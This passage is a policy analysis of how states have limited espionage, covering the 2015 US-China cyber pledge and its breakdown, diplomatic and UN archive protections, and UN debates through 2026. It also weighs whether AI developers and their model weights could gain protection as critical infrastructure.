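The versions without "knowingly" are slightly stricter, because a government that pays hackers could not use ignorance of what they stole as a defense. The British and Australian versions also do not specify whose advantage counts. The negotiators probably did not attach much weight to these differences. No version provides for inspections or penalties.

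Even a loosely worded promise was a change in Chinese policy. A few years earlier, China would not discuss industrial espionage, according to the Public Policy Forum's *Consultative on China Session 2 PPF report* (2018), a summary of Canadian discussions. According to the summary, countries with earlier agreements had also told Canada that spying had decreased.

### Why the pledge permits theft for national security

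Whether a theft breaches the pledge depends on whom the government means to help. Stealing the jet engine designs is outside the pledge if an intelligence service gives them to its air force to work out how fast the rival's fighters can climb, but it is a breach if the service gives them to a company that builds airliners. Many large aerospace companies build both fighters and airliners, and for them the answer would depend on what the service intended when it copied the files.

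The Americans wanted this test because they spied on foreign companies themselves. In September 2013 Brazilian television reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had spied on the state oil company Petrobras. Clapper replied that American agencies did collect economic and financial information, for example to warn of a financial crisis, but did not steal trade secrets for American companies. The pledge does not prohibit such collection. It also does not prohibit the theft of government secrets held by private contractors, as Carrier Management (2015) noted, so China could keep copying the designs of American fighter aircraft without breaking the pledge.

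Segal and Laskai write that Beijing had earlier called this distinction hypocritical. The complaint had some merit, because the distinction suited the American economy better than the Chinese one. An American agency that passed stolen designs to one private manufacturer would wrong that manufacturer's American competitors. The Chinese state owns many of the country's leading companies, so helping them is much the same as strengthening the state.

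The test is also very hard for outsiders to apply. FireEye's analysts often saw intruders take data that could serve military, security and economic ends, such as navigation technology. They wrote that nobody could firmly classify such thefts "without visibility into the data's end use". Even the end use is imperfect evidence of purpose, because an agency could steal files for the military and hand them to a manufacturer years later. *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from the American think tank CNAS, describes the result as a grey zone. Model weights would fall squarely within it because they can serve a company and an army equally well.

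### Counting intrusions before and after

CrowdStrike, another American security company, accused China of breaking the pledge within a month. Its software had blocked a series of intrusions at five technology and two pharmaceutical companies, beginning on 26 September, the day after the announcement. Addady (2015), writing for Fortune, counted 11 attempts on the company's timeline, the first before Xi had left the United States. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, linked the hackers to the Chinese government partly by the servers and software they used.

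PBS quotes CrowdStrike as arguing that the intrusions seemed to be aimed at trade secrets rather than traditional intelligence. emptywheel (2015), an American blog on national security, objected that this could not prove a breach, because the pledge concerns what a government does with the stolen data. The pledge's wording supports that objection, and CrowdStrike had stopped the intruders before they took anything. Still, it is hard to think of a military reason for breaking into two drug companies within two weeks.

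FireEye's June 2016 study contains the most detailed public count. It covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests, and includes only successful remote entries into a victim's network. FireEye found 262 of these from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 in American organisations' networks and 80 in 25 other countries. The data came from its breach investigations, the client networks it monitored and its security products, so the count is more complete for its customers than for other organisations.

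Segal and Laskai put the monthly figure at sixty in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. These figures must be for intrusions in progress, since sixty new ones a month would soon have exceeded the total of 262. The figure would also have fallen if victims expelled intruders sooner, though this can hardly explain a fall of more than 80 per cent.

The timing weakens the case that the pledge caused the decline. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit and shortly after the indictment of the five officers. Intrusions dropped again before Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. FireEye attributed the overall change to Xi's reorganisation of the military, the publicity about Chinese hacking and American pressure. Kevin Mandia, who had founded Mandiant and then ran FireEye, cited two of these causes, embarrassment over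 the 2013 report and the indictment (NDTV).

When FireEye published its findings, American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune. But 13 of the groups had broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the summit. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies in the semiconductor business, though FireEye did not see them take data. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently in preparation for stealing them.

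Spying on companies had grown again by 2018. In Axios' *China broke hacking pact before new tariff fight* (2018), Alperovitch said that the spying "never went entirely away, but the reductions were significant", and that the new targets included technology companies, law firms and medical manufacturers. That October CrowdStrike published a study of more than 25,000 attempted intrusions (CrowdStrike (2018)). State hackers accounted for 48 per cent of intrusion cases in the first half of the year, and Alperovitch ranked China the most active state against Western industry, according to The Register (2018). His colleague Adam Meyers said that the hackers returned in 2017 and were "back in full force" throughout 2018 (Insurance Journal (2019)).

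The FireEye and CrowdStrike figures can't be read as one series because FireEye counted successful intrusions and CrowdStrike counted attempts. Each also counted only among its own customers, and a company that gains customers sees more attempts even if the hackers are no more active. Both companies sell protection against the hackers they describe. Their accounts are somewhat more credible because they broadly agree and because FireEye reported a fall when a rise would have been better for its business.

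### The accusations of 2018

The American government made its case mainly through criminal charges. In November 2017 it charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage and private gain. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, accused China directly, saying it was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement".

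In an October 2018 indictment, US prosecutors accused two officers of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, and their hackers of stealing technology for an airliner engine while a Chinese state-owned company was developing a similar one. Few cases offer clearer evidence of commercial intent, but the alleged hacking ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge. Belgian police arrested another MSS officer, Xu Yanjun, in April 2018, and Belgium extradited him that October to the United States, where a jury later convicted him of trying to steal jet engine secrets. He worked mainly by cultivating an engineer, so his case fits the broader sentence in the passage on trade better than the cyber pledge.

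The indictment of 20 December 2018 is better evidence of a breach because the alleged hacking continued into that year. It accused two men who worked with the MSS of hacking companies that manage other companies' computer systems, and of using that access to reach the clients. The victims included more than 45 American technology companies. American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 pledge, and Britain said it broke China's promises to Britain and the G20. China denied the charges. The two men are charged with conspiracy to hack, wire fraud and identity theft. Prosecutors would not have to prove that Chinese companies received the data to convict them on any of these charges.

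Other governments reached similar conclusions. *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), by the Australian think tank ASPI and partners in the United States and Germany, which had its own understanding with China, drew on public reports and interviews with officials and security companies. It found China "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" in all three countries (quoted in Segal's *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*). An Australian media investigation found that attacks on Australian companies increased sharply in 2018, the year after Australia obtained its pledge (Inquirer's *Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets* (2018)). Members of the ASPI team wrote in Open Forum's *Fighting cyber-crime and state espionage* (2023) that state-backed theft of intellectual property was still rising.

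### Rival explanations for the collapse

James Lewis writes in his RUSI commentary that the pledge collapsed "after a few months" for two reasons. Both governments thought spying on companies for national security was justified, but China extended this to stealing purely commercial technology in order to build up its technological base. The Chinese government was also unable or unwilling to control private hackers, who stole from both Chinese and foreign competitors.

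His dates do not fit the other evidence well. CrowdStrike saw attempts on the first day but dated the real return to 2017, and Segal and Laskai describe a "three-year hiatus". His statement that the United States did not object may be true of the first months but not of 2018. The disagreement over national security more convincingly explains why the two sides could not settle the matter afterwards, since each could sincerely claim to have kept its word.

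Segal and Laskai offer two other explanations. One is that Beijing never meant to stop. It was already moving espionage from the PLA's easily detected hackers to the more skilled officers of the MSS, and it presented the temporary lull to Washington as a concession. This fits the early start of the decline and CrowdStrike's finding that the MSS was China's most active hacking service by 2018. It would also mean that the counts fell partly because more attacks went undetected. Segal therefore argues for measuring the damage to American economic interests rather than the number of attacks.

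The other explanation is that China stopped seeing a benefit in compliance once the Trump administration restricted Chinese investment and imposed tariffs. Segal and Laskai note that even in 2015, as attacks on the United States fell, China increased them elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia, which suggests that it was adjusting to diplomacy. But attacks on the United States began to return in 2017, before the main tariffs of 2018, so the trade war probably worsened them without starting them. The shift to the MSS seems to be the best single explanation, although it rests on companies' judgements about which Chinese agency employs which hackers.

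### Embassies and their files

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 protects embassies regardless of the spy's purpose. Article 22 bars the host state's officials from entering an embassy without the consent of the head of mission. Article 24 makes the embassy's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". Article 27 requires the host to permit and protect the embassy's official communications, including messages in code, and makes its official correspondence inviolable.

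These rules apply to spying itself. A host that steams open an ambassador's letter, copies it and reseals it has broken the rules, even though the letter arrives undamaged. The same reasoning applies to a copied file, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats electronic archives and correspondence as inviolable. A good motive is no defence, so a host that reads an embassy's messages to prevent a terrorist attack breaches the convention as much as one that reads them to win a trade negotiation. For diplomatic archives and correspondence, the long dispute over whether remote copying violates sovereignty therefore hardly matters.

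The protection is weaker against states other than the host. Article 22 mentions only the host's agents, and Article 24 does not specify whom it binds, so lawyers disagree about whether Japan, for example, may hack the Brazilian embassy in Paris. Article 40 requires third countries to protect official messages that pass through their territory, which seems to forbid tapping a cable to read them.

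The convention also restricts spying by embassies, since diplomats may gather information only by lawful means. When Iran defended the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by accusing its staff of espionage, the International Court of Justice held in 1980 that diplomatic law already provided a remedy for such abuses, which was for the host state to expel the diplomats or break off relations.

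States have long broken the rules that protect embassies' secrets. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States, which hung in his residence until technicians found a listening device in it in 1952. In 1984 the Americans discovered that Soviet agents had bugged 16 typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and consulate in Leningrad. In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had bugged the European Union's offices in Washington. No complete count is possible, because successful operations stay secret.

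Governments obey the rule against entering embassies much better than the rule against bugging them. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police stormed the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president. Mexico broke off relations and sued Ecuador at the International Court of Justice, and nearly every government in the Organization of American States condemned the raid. I can find no case in which bugging an embassy provoked a comparable reaction.

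### The archives of the United Nations

The UN has no territory or army, so its members gave it similar protection in the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. The UN's premises and archives are inviolable, and its property is immune from search and "any other form of interference". The convention also makes the papers of member states' delegates inviolable, so it protects the diplomats who negotiate in New York as well as the UN's own staff.

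In March 2003, as the Security Council debated the invasion of Iraq, the British newspaper *The Observer* published a memo in which the NSA asked for British help monitoring the delegations of undecided members. The following year Clare Short, who had resigned from the British cabinet, said she had read transcripts of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's private conversations. A UN spokesman said such bugging would be illegal. In August 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had broken the encryption of the UN's videoconferences a year earlier, and that the number of calls it could decrypt rose from 12 to 458 in about three weeks. The UN later said the United States had assured it that its communications "are not and will not be monitored", but the assurance did not cover past monitoring.

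Under the 1946 convention, the UN can ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on such disputes, and both sides must accept that opinion as decisive. The UN has used the Court to defend the immunity of its human rights experts but never over spying. A secretary-general who took the United States to court would be confronting the UN's largest contributor and relying mainly on leaked documents as evidence.

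### Timor-Leste's lawyer

In 2014 the Court did consider a seizure of secret documents, in a case between Timor-Leste and Australia. Timor-Leste alleged that Australian agents had planted listening devices in its government offices in 2004, under cover of an aid project, while the two countries were negotiating over oil and gas under the sea between them. It began an arbitration to have the resulting treaty declared invalid. On 3 December 2013, just before a hearing in the arbitration, Australia's domestic intelligence agency searched the Canberra office of Bernard Collaery, a lawyer for Timor-Leste, and took documents and electronic data.

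Two weeks later, Timor-Leste asked the International Court of Justice for urgent measures, including an assurance that Australia would not intercept communications between Timor-Leste and its lawyers. Australia's attorney-general promised that officials working on the dispute would not see the material, but kept the option of using it for national security. The judges thought this left too great a risk that the contents would spread.

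In its order of 3 March 2014 the Court imposed three duties on Australia while the case continued:

- to ensure that nobody used the material to Timor-Leste's disadvantage (by 12 votes to 4);
- to keep the documents, data and any copies under seal (by 12 votes to 4);
- not to "interfere in any way in communications" between Timor-Leste and its legal advisers about the arbitration, future negotiations on the maritime boundary or related proceedings (by 15 votes to 1).

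Only the third duty covers spying. Listening to a lawyer's telephone calls would naturally count as interference, and Timor-Leste had asked for protection against exactly that. The Court reasoned that the equality of states plausibly gives a state the right to conduct an arbitration or negotiations without interference from the other side. That reasoning does not depend on the involvement of an embassy, a threshold of harm or the location of a server.

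The order's reach is still limited. At that stage the judges needed to find only that the right was plausible, and they never reached a final judgment, because Australia returned the documents in 2015 and Timor-Leste dropped the case. Neither the Court nor the arbitration ruled on whether the alleged bugging of 2004 was lawful. The arbitration ended after the two countries agreed to negotiate a sea boundary, which they fixed by treaty in 2018. A state could rely on the order only if it had a pending legal dispute with the state spying on it and that state accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

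### The failed "no-spy" talks

Germany tried for something broader at about the same time. In August 2013, weeks before a German election and amid anger over the Snowden leaks, Chancellor Angela Merkel's chief of staff announced that the United States had offered talks on an agreement not to spy on each other. In October it emerged that the NSA had apparently targeted Merkel's mobile phone. Diplomatic law did not protect the phone, because she was not a diplomat posted abroad. Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable, and German officials travelled to Washington to negotiate.

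By January 2014 German newspapers were reporting that the talks had all but failed. That month Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies "unless there is a compelling national security purpose". He could withdraw that promise at any time, and it did not cover ministers or officials. When Merkel visited Washington in May, he denied that his government had offered a no-spy agreement and then withdrawn it, and said that the United States had no blanket agreement of that kind with any country.

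The claim covers even Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share much of their intelligence with the United States. A draft NSA directive from 2005, which *The Guardian* published in 2013, provided for monitoring these countries' citizens even without their governments' permission, although the five allies are widely believed not to spy on each other.

Germany had little to bargain with. German spying did not worry Washington much, so a mutual ban offered the United States few benefits, and every other ally would have asked for the same terms. Germany also relied on American warnings about terrorism, so any threat to end cooperation was hard to believe. In July 2014, after police arrested a German intelligence employee suspected of selling documents to the CIA, Germany told the agency's senior officer in Berlin to leave. Germany's moral position weakened when German media reported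 that its own foreign intelligence service had listened to American officials and helped the NSA spy on European targets.

### What the accepted limits have in common

The failure of the German talks makes it easier to see what the successful limits had.

| Limit | Who gains from it | Subject | How a breach comes to light | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on entering embassies | Every state with embassies abroad | A building | At once | Broken relations, lawsuits |
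| Ban on reading embassies' and the UN's secrets | Every state, though skilled spies gain less | Files and messages | Rarely, often years later | Usually a protest |
| US–China pledge | Mainly the United States | Business secrets stolen for companies | The victim may find the intruder but not the purpose | Sanctions, while the threat lasted |
| Order in the Timor-Leste case | Mainly Timor-Leste | Lawyers' communications in one dispute | The search was open, but interception would be secret | Breach of a binding order |
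| US–German agreement (never concluded) | Mainly Germany | All spying | Rarely | Little that Germany could impose |

Reciprocity best explains the embassy rules, since every government tempted to storm a foreign embassy has diplomats of its own abroad. The 2015 pledge was less balanced, so China had to receive something else in exchange, a summit without sanctions. It had received that by the time Xi flew home, which may be partly why its restraint did not last. China had even less incentive to keep its similar pledges to Canada and Australia, since neither country had threatened anything comparable to sanctions.

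States agree more easily to narrow limits on spying. Each limit they have accepted left most spying untouched, so intelligence services had to give up only a small part of their work or, in the American case, something they said they did not do. The missile treaties' clauses on satellites were also narrow.

Whether states keep a limit they have accepted seems to depend most on how visible a breach would be. The Vienna Convention bars entering an embassy without permission as strongly as it bars intercepting its messages, but the governments that signed it respect the ban on entry far more. This fits the simple repeated-game model, in which a pact that both sides would prefer to keep fails if cheating is unlikely to be discovered. The importance of visibility is also an argument against rules that depend on the intruder's intent, because a victim may catch the thief in its network and still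 be unable to show a breach. If a design is stolen, the best proof may be a competitor's finished product, which can take years to appear.

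## How a new kind of target gains protection, and where AI developers stand

Embassies gained their protection over several centuries, whereas AI developers have held files worth stealing for only a few years. None of the eleven UN norms mentions AI developers, but there are three ways to bring them under the norms. A government can designate them as critical infrastructure at home, states can name them as an example in a UN report, or states can agree on a new norm that expressly protects them.

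| Route | Who has to agree | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| National designation | One government | British data centres, 2024 | The target counts as that state's critical infrastructure under norms 13(f), 13(g) and 13(h) |
| Mention in a UN report | All member states, by consensus | Health care, 2021 | Other states have accepted in writing that the target matters |
| New norm | All member states, by consensus | None since 2015 | An expectation with its own wording and conditions |

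### Designation by one government

National designation is by far the easiest route to protection. In the second OEWG's final report, published by the United Nations in July 2025, states agreed twice that each of them decides which infrastructure it designates as critical. No UN body keeps a list or sets a test, and a government need not disclose its decision.

States are at very different stages of identifying their critical infrastructure. At the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026, Ghana reported thirteen designated sectors, while Kiribati said it was still working out for the first time what its critical infrastructure was (UN, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026, transcript).

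A government can add a new target quickly. In January 2017, three months after American intelligence agencies accused Russia of interfering in the presidential election, the secretary of homeland security, Jeh Johnson, designated election infrastructure as critical. The designation covers voter registration databases, voting machines and the places where officials store them. Johnson said it made clear, at home and abroad, that elections had the protections of critical infrastructure. Several state governments had opposed the designation because they feared federal control of elections, but Johnson did not need their consent.

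The weakness of this route is that only one government makes the designation. Other states have accepted its right to designate, so they can hardly object to a particular choice, but they have not promised to take the choice seriously. If a government designated half its economy, its rivals would probably ignore the list.

### Being named in a UN report

The 2015 norms do not name any sectors. Health care was the first to get special treatment, during the coronavirus pandemic. In March 2020 a cyberattack forced the university hospital in Brno to postpone operations while its laboratory was testing for the virus. The Czech Republic was among the states that then pressed the first OEWG for a response. In March 2021 all member states agreed that the pandemic had accentuated the importance of protecting medical facilities through the existing norms on critical infrastructure. They did not write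 a new norm for hospitals. The sixth GGE's guidance followed two months later.

Elections entered the UN texts after a proposed norm to protect them failed. In 2018 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and experts with Dutch government support, drafted a norm against operations intended to disrupt the technical systems behind elections. Ecuador proposed similar wording to the first OEWG, which did not adopt it. But states recorded their concern about operations that undermine trust in electoral processes, and the sixth GGE listed those processes among its examples of critical sectors.

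The "public core" of the internet has a similar history. The Dutch scholar Dennis Broeders used the phrase in 2015 for the parts of the internet that everybody depends on, such as the systems that route traffic and translate names into addresses. He argued that states should treat them as a common good and not interfere with them. The Global Commission turned this into a draft norm in 2017, and the Netherlands took it to the first OEWG. The agreed report uses the commission's other key phrase, the "general availability or integrity" of the internet, but not "public core". Governments evidently found that wording easier to accept than a new category with unclear boundaries.

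Undersea cables came later. In the 2025 report, states highlighted the need to secure them against malicious activity that could cause "significant damage or disruption to telecommunications", citing nothing earlier than their 2024 progress report. Several cables off West Africa had failed that year, and Ghana reminded the July 2026 plenary of the effect on its digital services. Cables are among the oldest targets of spies, but the passage on securing them does not cover tapping, because tapping does not disrupt calls or data.

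Humanitarian organisations are a partial exception to this concern with disruption. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disclosed that intruders had accessed personal data on more than 515,000 people, many of them missing or separated from their families. In the 2025 report, states express serious concern about malicious activity against such organisations because it may stop them from working safely and independently and undermine trust in them. Stealing a list of refugees can cause both harms even if every computer keeps running. Although states did not mention theft, this is the clearest case of an agreed text covering a kind of target whose main harm came from stolen data.

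AI has begun to appear in the same way. In 2025 states named data centres and cloud services among the technologies increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity. They also stressed the need to ensure the "safety and security of AI systems" and of the data used to train them. Both statements are in the chapter on threats, so they express concern but set no norm about what states should leave alone.

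| Target | Chapter or guidance that mentions it | Harm that states had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Norms chapter of the first OEWG's report; GGE guidance of 2021 | Disruption |
| Electoral processes | Threats chapter of the first OEWG's report; GGE guidance of 2021 | Disruption and loss of trust |
| The internet's general availability or integrity | Both chapters of the first OEWG's report; GGE guidance of 2021 | Disruption |
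| Undersea cables | Threats chapters of 2024 and 2025 | Damage and disruption |
| Humanitarian organisations | Threats chapters of 2024 and 2025 | Disruption and loss of trust |
| Data centres and cloud services | Threats chapter of 2025 | "Widespread consequences" |
| AI systems and their training data | Threats chapter of 2025 | Unspecified |

The usual first step is a mention in the threats chapter. A sector gains more when states or their experts connect it to a particular norm, as they did for hospitals. In July 2026, Vanuatu sought that connection for a new target by asking other states to affirm that systems for disaster warning and relief fall "squarely within the protection" of the norms on critical infrastructure. A government could make almost the same request for AI developers. But every other government would have to let the wording pass, and Vanuatu's early warning network is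 a much easier cause to support than a rich American company.

### New norms that states turned down

States have added no norms to the list since 2015, although they have repeatedly agreed that they could. Most of the rejected proposals appear in the annex to the 2021 summary by the chair of the first OEWG.

| Proposal | Proposed by | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the internet's public core alone | Netherlands | States adopted part of the wording but no norm |
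| No operations intended to disrupt election systems | Ecuador | States named electoral processes as a concern |
| No attempted disruption of critical infrastructure | Armenia | Not adopted |
| Condemn and prevent attempted threats to critical infrastructure | Iran | Not adopted |
| No cyber espionage against other states | China | Not adopted, though in 2025 states noted the growing relevance of data security |
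| A norm on access to information technology | Put to the OEWG | In 2025 states noted a proposal on access to security products as a way of building confidence |
| A norm on countermeasures | Put to the OEWG | Not adopted |

The proposals that had a lasting effect concerned a particular thing that everyone uses, while proposals to extend the ban from damage to attempts, threats or spying had almost none. The sample is small, and who made each proposal must also have mattered, since Western governments were unlikely to accept wording from Iran or China that they might have considered from the Netherlands. Still, protecting AI developers against sabotage would mean adding a target, and protecting them against theft would also mean forbidding more kinds of conduct.

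States in the second OEWG failed to agree on a checklist of practical steps, even though it adds no norms, and passed it to the Global Mechanism for further discussion. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* (Rupp, 2026), a paper for interface, a Berlin think tank, cites this failure as an example of how hard it is to turn UN language into practice.

The second OEWG ended by putting both camps' positions in one paragraph. States agreed that writing new norms and carrying out existing ones "were not mutually exclusive" and could happen in parallel. They also recorded that several proposals for new norms were still under discussion. Digital Watch reported that some countries left the closing session disappointed with the balance between new and existing norms.

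### The norms debate of July 2026

The Global Mechanism took up norms on the afternoon of 21 July 2026, the date on the EU's published statement (EU, 2026). Delegations made 35 statements. The UN's transcript comes from speech recognition, and the UN warns that it is not an official record. It contains at least one clear error. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, announced Morocco after Italy, but in the transcript the next speaker refers to his country as Bangladesh, which had spoken earlier that afternoon on another subject. The speech is almost certainly Morocco's.

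Most speakers, including the Pacific Islands Forum, the EU, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Nigeria, wanted to carry out the existing norms before anyone drafted more. Small states gave the most concrete reasons. Tonga recalled that ransomware had encrypted its national health information system the year before, and said that time the Mechanism spent on new language would be lost to helping states apply the existing norms. Kiribati said it had neither the delegates nor the experts for an open-ended renegotiation. Israel argued that compliance should come first because some states were already flouting the norms they had agreed to.

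"Implementation first" is a reasonable order of work, but nobody said how much implementation would be enough. Because the 193 states are at very different stages of implementation, a government that dislikes a proposal can always say it is too early. Kiribati made the most helpful suggestion, which was to use the review conference to consider what more was needed "on the evidence of experience".

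Brazil argued that the norms have lasted because they were drafted around actions, not specific technologies. By that standard a norm for AI developers looks like a mistake, because a rule about today's models could be out of date within a few years. But norm 13(k) protects a specific kind of organisation, the emergency response team, and it has not become outdated. Brazil was open to new norms as long as states agreed them by consensus and within the Mechanism. Thailand was also open to them, provided they did not impose burdens beyond states' capacities or serve to exclude anyone from technology.

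Four delegations went further, including Morocco and Cuba. Morocco said the list should not be "set in stone", gave AI as a reason, and hoped the thematic groups would eventually bring concrete proposals. Cuba wanted a binding treaty with permanent monitoring and saw voluntary norms as an intermediate step.

Iran asked the chair to compile states' proposals for new norms into one consolidated draft, starting from the 2021 annex, and to run talks on it alongside those on the checklist. The subjects it named were data security, the accountability of private companies, and the use of information technology for sanctions. It complained that work on implementation had advanced while no comparable process existed for new norms, contrary to what states had agreed. Iran had a good case on procedure, since the 2025 report does provide for work on both in parallel. But the draft might include a norm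 on corporate accountability, which would place expectations on technology companies, and AI developers would be an obvious target.

### What China proposed

China asked for new norms on AI, data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains. It was the only delegation to mention frontier AI models. According to the transcript, its delegate said states should "establish a barrier for the frontier AI models" and guard against the security and geopolitical risks of combining AI with cyber technology.

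This much more probably means guardrails on what the models may do than a barrier to keep thieves out, because the rest of the sentence is about risks that AI poses. If so, China's proposal on AI would restrain developers rather than protect them.

China wanted a norm under which states should not use cyber means to damage each other's critical infrastructure, and gave energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government as examples. The transcript then reads "not show that damage or steal key data from other countries' critical infrastructure", which is garbled but most likely meant that states should not damage or steal such data either.

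Software transcribed an interpreter's version of the speech, so the exact wording is uncertain, but two earlier texts support this reading. In its proposals to the first OEWG, China listed the theft of important data as a form of espionage that states should renounce. In its Global Initiative on Data Security of September 2020, it asked states to oppose the theft of important data from other states' critical infrastructure, which is nearly the same phrase.

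If this reading is right, China has asked the UN's permanent cyber body for a norm that would forbid copying data as well as causing damage, at least for some targets. As transcribed, the proposal also leaves out the condition that an operation must break international law to be forbidden. It would cover an AI developer only if that developer counted as critical infrastructure. China's list of examples does not mention AI, but it ends with "other key information infrastructure".

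### The American and Russian positions

The United States did not speak in the norms debate, so its response to China's proposal is unknown. Almost all of its usual allies preferred to apply the existing norms, which was also the American position when the OEWG began.

Russia spoke only to answer Ukraine, which had accused it of attacking energy and telecommunications networks. It said more at other points in the week. NAIIS (2026), a Russian association for international information security, reports that the Russian delegation particularly emphasised legally binding agreements. The association's representative had told a preparatory meeting on 17 July that the Mechanism's most important function was to move towards such obligations, taking into account Russia's idea of a UN convention. Ukraine answered this argument by saying that the UN Charter is already binding and that Russia breaks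 it anyway.

Russia therefore wants a treaty, which is a stronger instrument than the norm China wants, but it has not publicly asked for protection of frontier AI developers. It also wants to keep its veto over other states' proposals, and it insisted on consensus at the organisational session in March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*.

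### What happens next at the UN

López closed the debate by noting the emphasis on implementation and the calls to consider additional norms. In those remarks, she did not address Iran's request for a draft. The subject will return, because the agenda states adopted covers both the 2026 and 2027 plenaries.

The thematic groups do not meet until December 2026, so as of early October they have produced nothing. DTG 1, the group on specific challenges, is the most relevant here. China asked the group to seriously consider China's proposals. South Africa and Malawi wanted it to examine norms 13(f), 13(g) and 13(h), and the African Union wanted it to take up both critical infrastructure and AI. Switzerland came closest to AI developers' concerns by asking for discussion of "data poisoning" (planting false or malicious examples in a model's training data) and the manipulation of AI systems.

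Rupp advises European governments to propose critical infrastructure as DTG 1's subject for its first two years. If other states agree, the group could recommend a sentence on AI developers as early as July 2027. A new norm would almost certainly take longer. EU Cyber Direct sees another opening because López also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. It warns, however, that the two sets of talks could proceed separately.

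### Data centres and AI developers in national rules

Governments have moved faster to protect data centres than to protect the companies that train models in them. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, its first addition to that category since 2015. Operators gained a dedicated team of officials and priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre. The designation does not cover a company just because it develops models, so it applies to any data centres that Google DeepMind might use in Britain but not to its research organisation in London. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill that would place security duties on data centres of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself.

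The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 lists the types of company that have to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The list includes larger providers of data centre and cloud services, but not AI developers. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet might qualify as a cloud provider, but a data centre it runs only for its own training does not count as a data centre service. The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap. Since August 2025, it has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware behind it. This duty does not make the developer critical infrastructure.

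Chinese regulations from 2021 cover important systems in sectors such as telecommunications, energy, transport, water, finance, public services, e-government and defence technology. Each sector's regulator decides which operators qualify and notifies them, but the list is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a Chinese AI developer such as DeepSeek is on it.

The Chinese definition, unlike the American one, covers data leaks, which matters for model weights. A Chinese system can qualify if its destruction, its loss of function or a leak of its data could gravely harm national security or the public interest. The American statute of 2001 refers only to the "incapacity or destruction" of systems and assets. China's UN proposal follows its domestic law closely, down to the order of the sectors.

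| Jurisdiction | Data centres | Frontier AI developers | Can the effects of data theft justify designation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No sector of their own, though existing sectors may cover some | No sector of their own | Not on the wording of the 2001 statute |
| Britain | Designated since 2024 | Not designated as such | Probably, since the definition includes the "compromise" of assets |
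| EU | Listed, except those a company runs for itself | Not listed, though some may qualify as cloud providers | Companies qualify by type and size, not by the effects of an attack |
| China | May qualify | May qualify, but the list is secret | Yes, a data leak can be enough |

### The proposal for an American AI sector

A 2013 presidential directive names sixteen critical infrastructure sectors in the United States, including information technology, communications and the defence industrial base. AI is not on the list. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the president to add it and makes the case in *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026.

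ARI's sector has four parts: the "brains" (model design, training, evaluation and weights), the data centres and other hardware that run AI, the design and manufacture of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. ARI also counts power plants and transmission lines that serve a data centre on its own site. Such a sector would reach far beyond the few companies that train frontier models.

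The group measures its sector against four tests that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, proposed in 2021. To qualify, a sector must consist of assets with a common function, its disruption must have debilitating effects, existing rules must be inadequate to manage its risks, and designation must bring real coordination benefits.

ARI's evidence on the second test mostly shows how widely people use AI. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees and 51 per cent of state and local government employees used AI applications several times a week or daily. American agencies use AI to review drug applications and analyse border crossings, and banks have relied on it for more than a decade to detect fraud. None of this shows that the services would stop if a model went down for a day, which the word "debilitating" seems to require. The evidence on dependence may well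 become stronger, since software companies already use AI to write a large share of their code.

ARI's best argument is that only a handful of companies build the models on which other sectors rely, so a hidden flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it. No bank or hospital can manage that risk alone. This concentration also helps ARI's case on the third test, although a sceptic could reply that the information technology sector has the same problem with operating systems and cloud services and already has a lead agency.

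ARI's list of threats includes distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It describes the most capable models as targets that foreign adversaries want to "distill, replicate, and degrade". Only degrading a model is disruption, so ARI's case for designation rests partly on theft. The statute's definition is not based on theft, so the president would have to justify the sector by what would happen if AI systems failed. Once the sector existed, it could include model weights regardless of why it was created.

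### What designation would change at home

Under ARI's plan the government would choose a lead agency for AI, decide which organisations belong to the sector, set up channels for sharing information about threats, and develop security standards. The developers would gain a regular contact in government and warnings about attacks on their competitors. Designation alone would not require them to protect their weights any better, nor would it give the executive the power to set minimum security standards, which ARI asks Congress to grant.

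Election infrastructure shows that such a decision can bring practical help, but also that a government can easily neglect the decision later. After 2017 federal officials offered local election offices security tests and advice, and supported a centre where they could share information about threats. In early 2025 the government cut off the centre's funding, although it kept the designation.

### What designation would change under the UN norms

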